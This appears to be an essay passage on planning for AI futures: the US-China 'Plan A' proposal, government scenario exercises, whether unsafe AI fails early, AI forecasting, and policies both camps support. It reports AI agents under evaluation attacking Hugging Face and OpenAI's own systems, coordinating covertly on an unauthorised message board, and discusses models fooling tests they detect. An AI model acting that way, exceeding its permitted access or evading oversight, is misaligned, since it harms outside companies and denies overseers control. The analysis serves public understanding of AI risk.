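In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the proposal as an arms control deal in which the two countries would jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that each could take time to make its systems safe without fearing that the other was cutting corners. Semafor reports that the idea has already drawn criticism from people who want faster AI development and don't believe that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

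The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation that is "plausible enough to aim for", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. So the fact that the agreement will probably never happen is not an objection to the plan.

A detailed plan of this kind can show people what they need to prepare before countries sign an agreement, such as a way for each country to check what the other is doing. It also lets critics object to a particular step instead of arguing about whether cooperation is possible in general. It might make an agreement more likely, because ministers may be more willing to negotiate once they see how a deal could work.

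But it can't show that the two governments will agree, and people who take this for granted may neglect to work for it. The campaign group that assumed a fishing treaty made this mistake when it paid for monitoring instead of lobbying. Kokotajlo does discuss how the two countries might reach a deal, and what is most likely to happen if they don't, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise.

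A planner also needs to ask how much each piece of work would help without the agreement. Suppose the agreement has a 10 percent chance of happening. One team could design inspections that add 20 units of safety with an agreement and none without it. Another could design disclosure rules for companies that add 10 units with an agreement and 5 without it. On average, the inspections would add 2 units and the disclosure rules 5.5, but someone who plans as if the agreement is certain would choose the inspections.

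In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a proposal much like the second one. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, in a form that others can verify. The group presented this as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI. On the same day, it published its forecast that the explosion in AI research would probably begin in 2027. If the forecast is right, the two governments have much less time to reach an agreement than Plan A gives them.

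### Official scenarios

Official bodies have mostly avoided assuming a single future. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) sets out four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, called Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The office first developed such scenarios in 2023 and published the new set in June 2026 to help departments with long-term planning.

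A ministry could use the five scenarios to test, for example, a ten-year programme to train office workers. If the programme looked sensible in four scenarios and wasteful in Take-Off, the ministry would know to watch for signs of Take-Off. To decide whether to go ahead, it would still need some idea of how likely Take-Off is and how much money the programme would waste in that case, because passing in four scenarios out of five doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of success.

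It is hard to point to a decision that these exercises have changed. The OECD says its scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is another assessment, not a policy. The British document is labelled "not a statement of policy", and the office's foresight team offers to help departments apply it. By comparison, the Californian water agency used its test results to argue for particular measures with its partners. Scenarios are more likely to influence a decision if planners begin with a specific decision they need to make.

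### Do unsafe systems fail in minor settings first?

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about misalignment rests partly on a testable claim. They argue that a system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a dangerous system would fail these earlier tests. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

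This protects people only if the fault appears early and somebody notices it and responds before the system gets more power. The first condition is the most doubtful if an AI can tell when people are testing it. Suppose a test catches a dangerous system 80 percent of the time. Three independent tests would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time, but if a system that fools one test fools them all, three tests still miss it 20 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some AI models already behave deceptively, but regard this as an engineering problem. They point out that researchers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

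The events of 2026 partly test these assumptions. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how it happened.

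This partly fits the claim, because the agents misbehaved before anyone had given them control of something vital, and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers. But the early setting was not minor, because the agents reached a real company from inside a test. OpenAI was also slow to notice. Hugging Face had shut out the last agents on 13 July, but OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, when other agents broke into its own systems. 80,000 Hours warns that a target with weaker security could have suffered much more.

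People drew very different lessons from the attack. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares it to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that got out of control in 1988 and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the first computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers. The essay treats such accidents as chances to learn, but points out that building a wider network of these teams took more than 15 years and that nobody has that long now. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

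Even if a company released only models that passed its tests, that would not prevent harm during testing, which is when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Passing the tests may not prove much either. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that one of the three dangers it covers is misalignment in high-stakes settings. A model that has done no great harm in such settings may be safe, or it may not yet be capable enough to cause it.

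If a model has behaved well only because it isn't capable enough to do otherwise, its record is a poor guide to how the next, more capable model will behave, just as the old Mustang's years in Alaska were a poor test of its air conditioning. Outside reviewers can help by looking for faults the record doesn't reveal. After METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the danger of AI automating research, it expected the company to revise the public version.

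The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a weaker claim than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Some dangerous behaviour appears early, while the damage is still limited. A planner shouldn't assume that it will always appear in a harmless place, or that someone will notice in time.

### Can AI predict events better than trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially teams of people with simple software. They think that chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, and that good human forecasters are already close to that limit. If so, AI would have no decisive advantage over people in an important kind of judgement, which would make AI easier to control.

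Figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggest that the prediction has not yet failed but looks less secure. AI models have passed the median member of the public. They were still about 20 percent behind "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record, a gap of roughly a year's progress at recent rates. If the trend stays linear, the models will catch up by mid-2027.

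Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to come close to the best people and then level off. Models that caught up with the best people would not refute this, but models that kept improving well past them would. However, Narayanan and Kapoor count the help people get from AI as part of human ability. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes their claim true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people.

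A fairer test would compare AI working alone with AI working alongside skilled forecasters. In chess, teams of people and computers beat computers alone for some years, but by about 2013 the human partner added nothing. If the same happens in forecasting, people working with AI will do no better than AI alone.

The same critique cites a study in which GPT-4 usually persuaded people better than human opponents did in debates. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is narrower. They doubt that AI will be much better than people at getting someone to act against their own interests, and people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate.

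### Measures that both camps support

Planners can't assume that a forecast is safe just because rival experts share it. In the joint statement, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. The prediction may not have been meant to cover mathematics, but it is hard to feel confident about the rest of it. Both also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but two *AI 2027* authors have since helped produce forecasts with much earlier dates.

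Their agreement about policy has lasted better, because most of it doesn't depend on a date. According to Asterisk, they all support these measures:

- Developers of the most advanced AI should disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test the systems during training as well as afterwards.
- Governments should hire people who understand AI, strengthen protection for whistleblowers, and give independent safety researchers legal protection.
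- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Today's systems should not have independent control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Researchers should work on alignment, and also on ways to control AI that will work if alignment fails.
- Governments should watch for companies making rapid advances in secret.

They also think it is generally good for useful AI to spread through the economy, partly because people will learn more about its strengths and dangers.

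Treating every system as possibly misaligned is a better planning assumption than expecting unsafe systems to fail early. The precaution takes some time and money even if a system is safe, but if it isn't, people will already have limited the damage it can do. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to apply the precaution during testing as well as after release.

The two camps disagree about whether these shared measures are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without solving alignment. *AI 2027* predicts that controls other than alignment will fail as AI becomes much more capable than people, so on that view the measures are only a start.

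In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the US federal government had yet to take concrete action even on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a system of government in which too many people can block a decision, and no forecast of AI will solve that problem.
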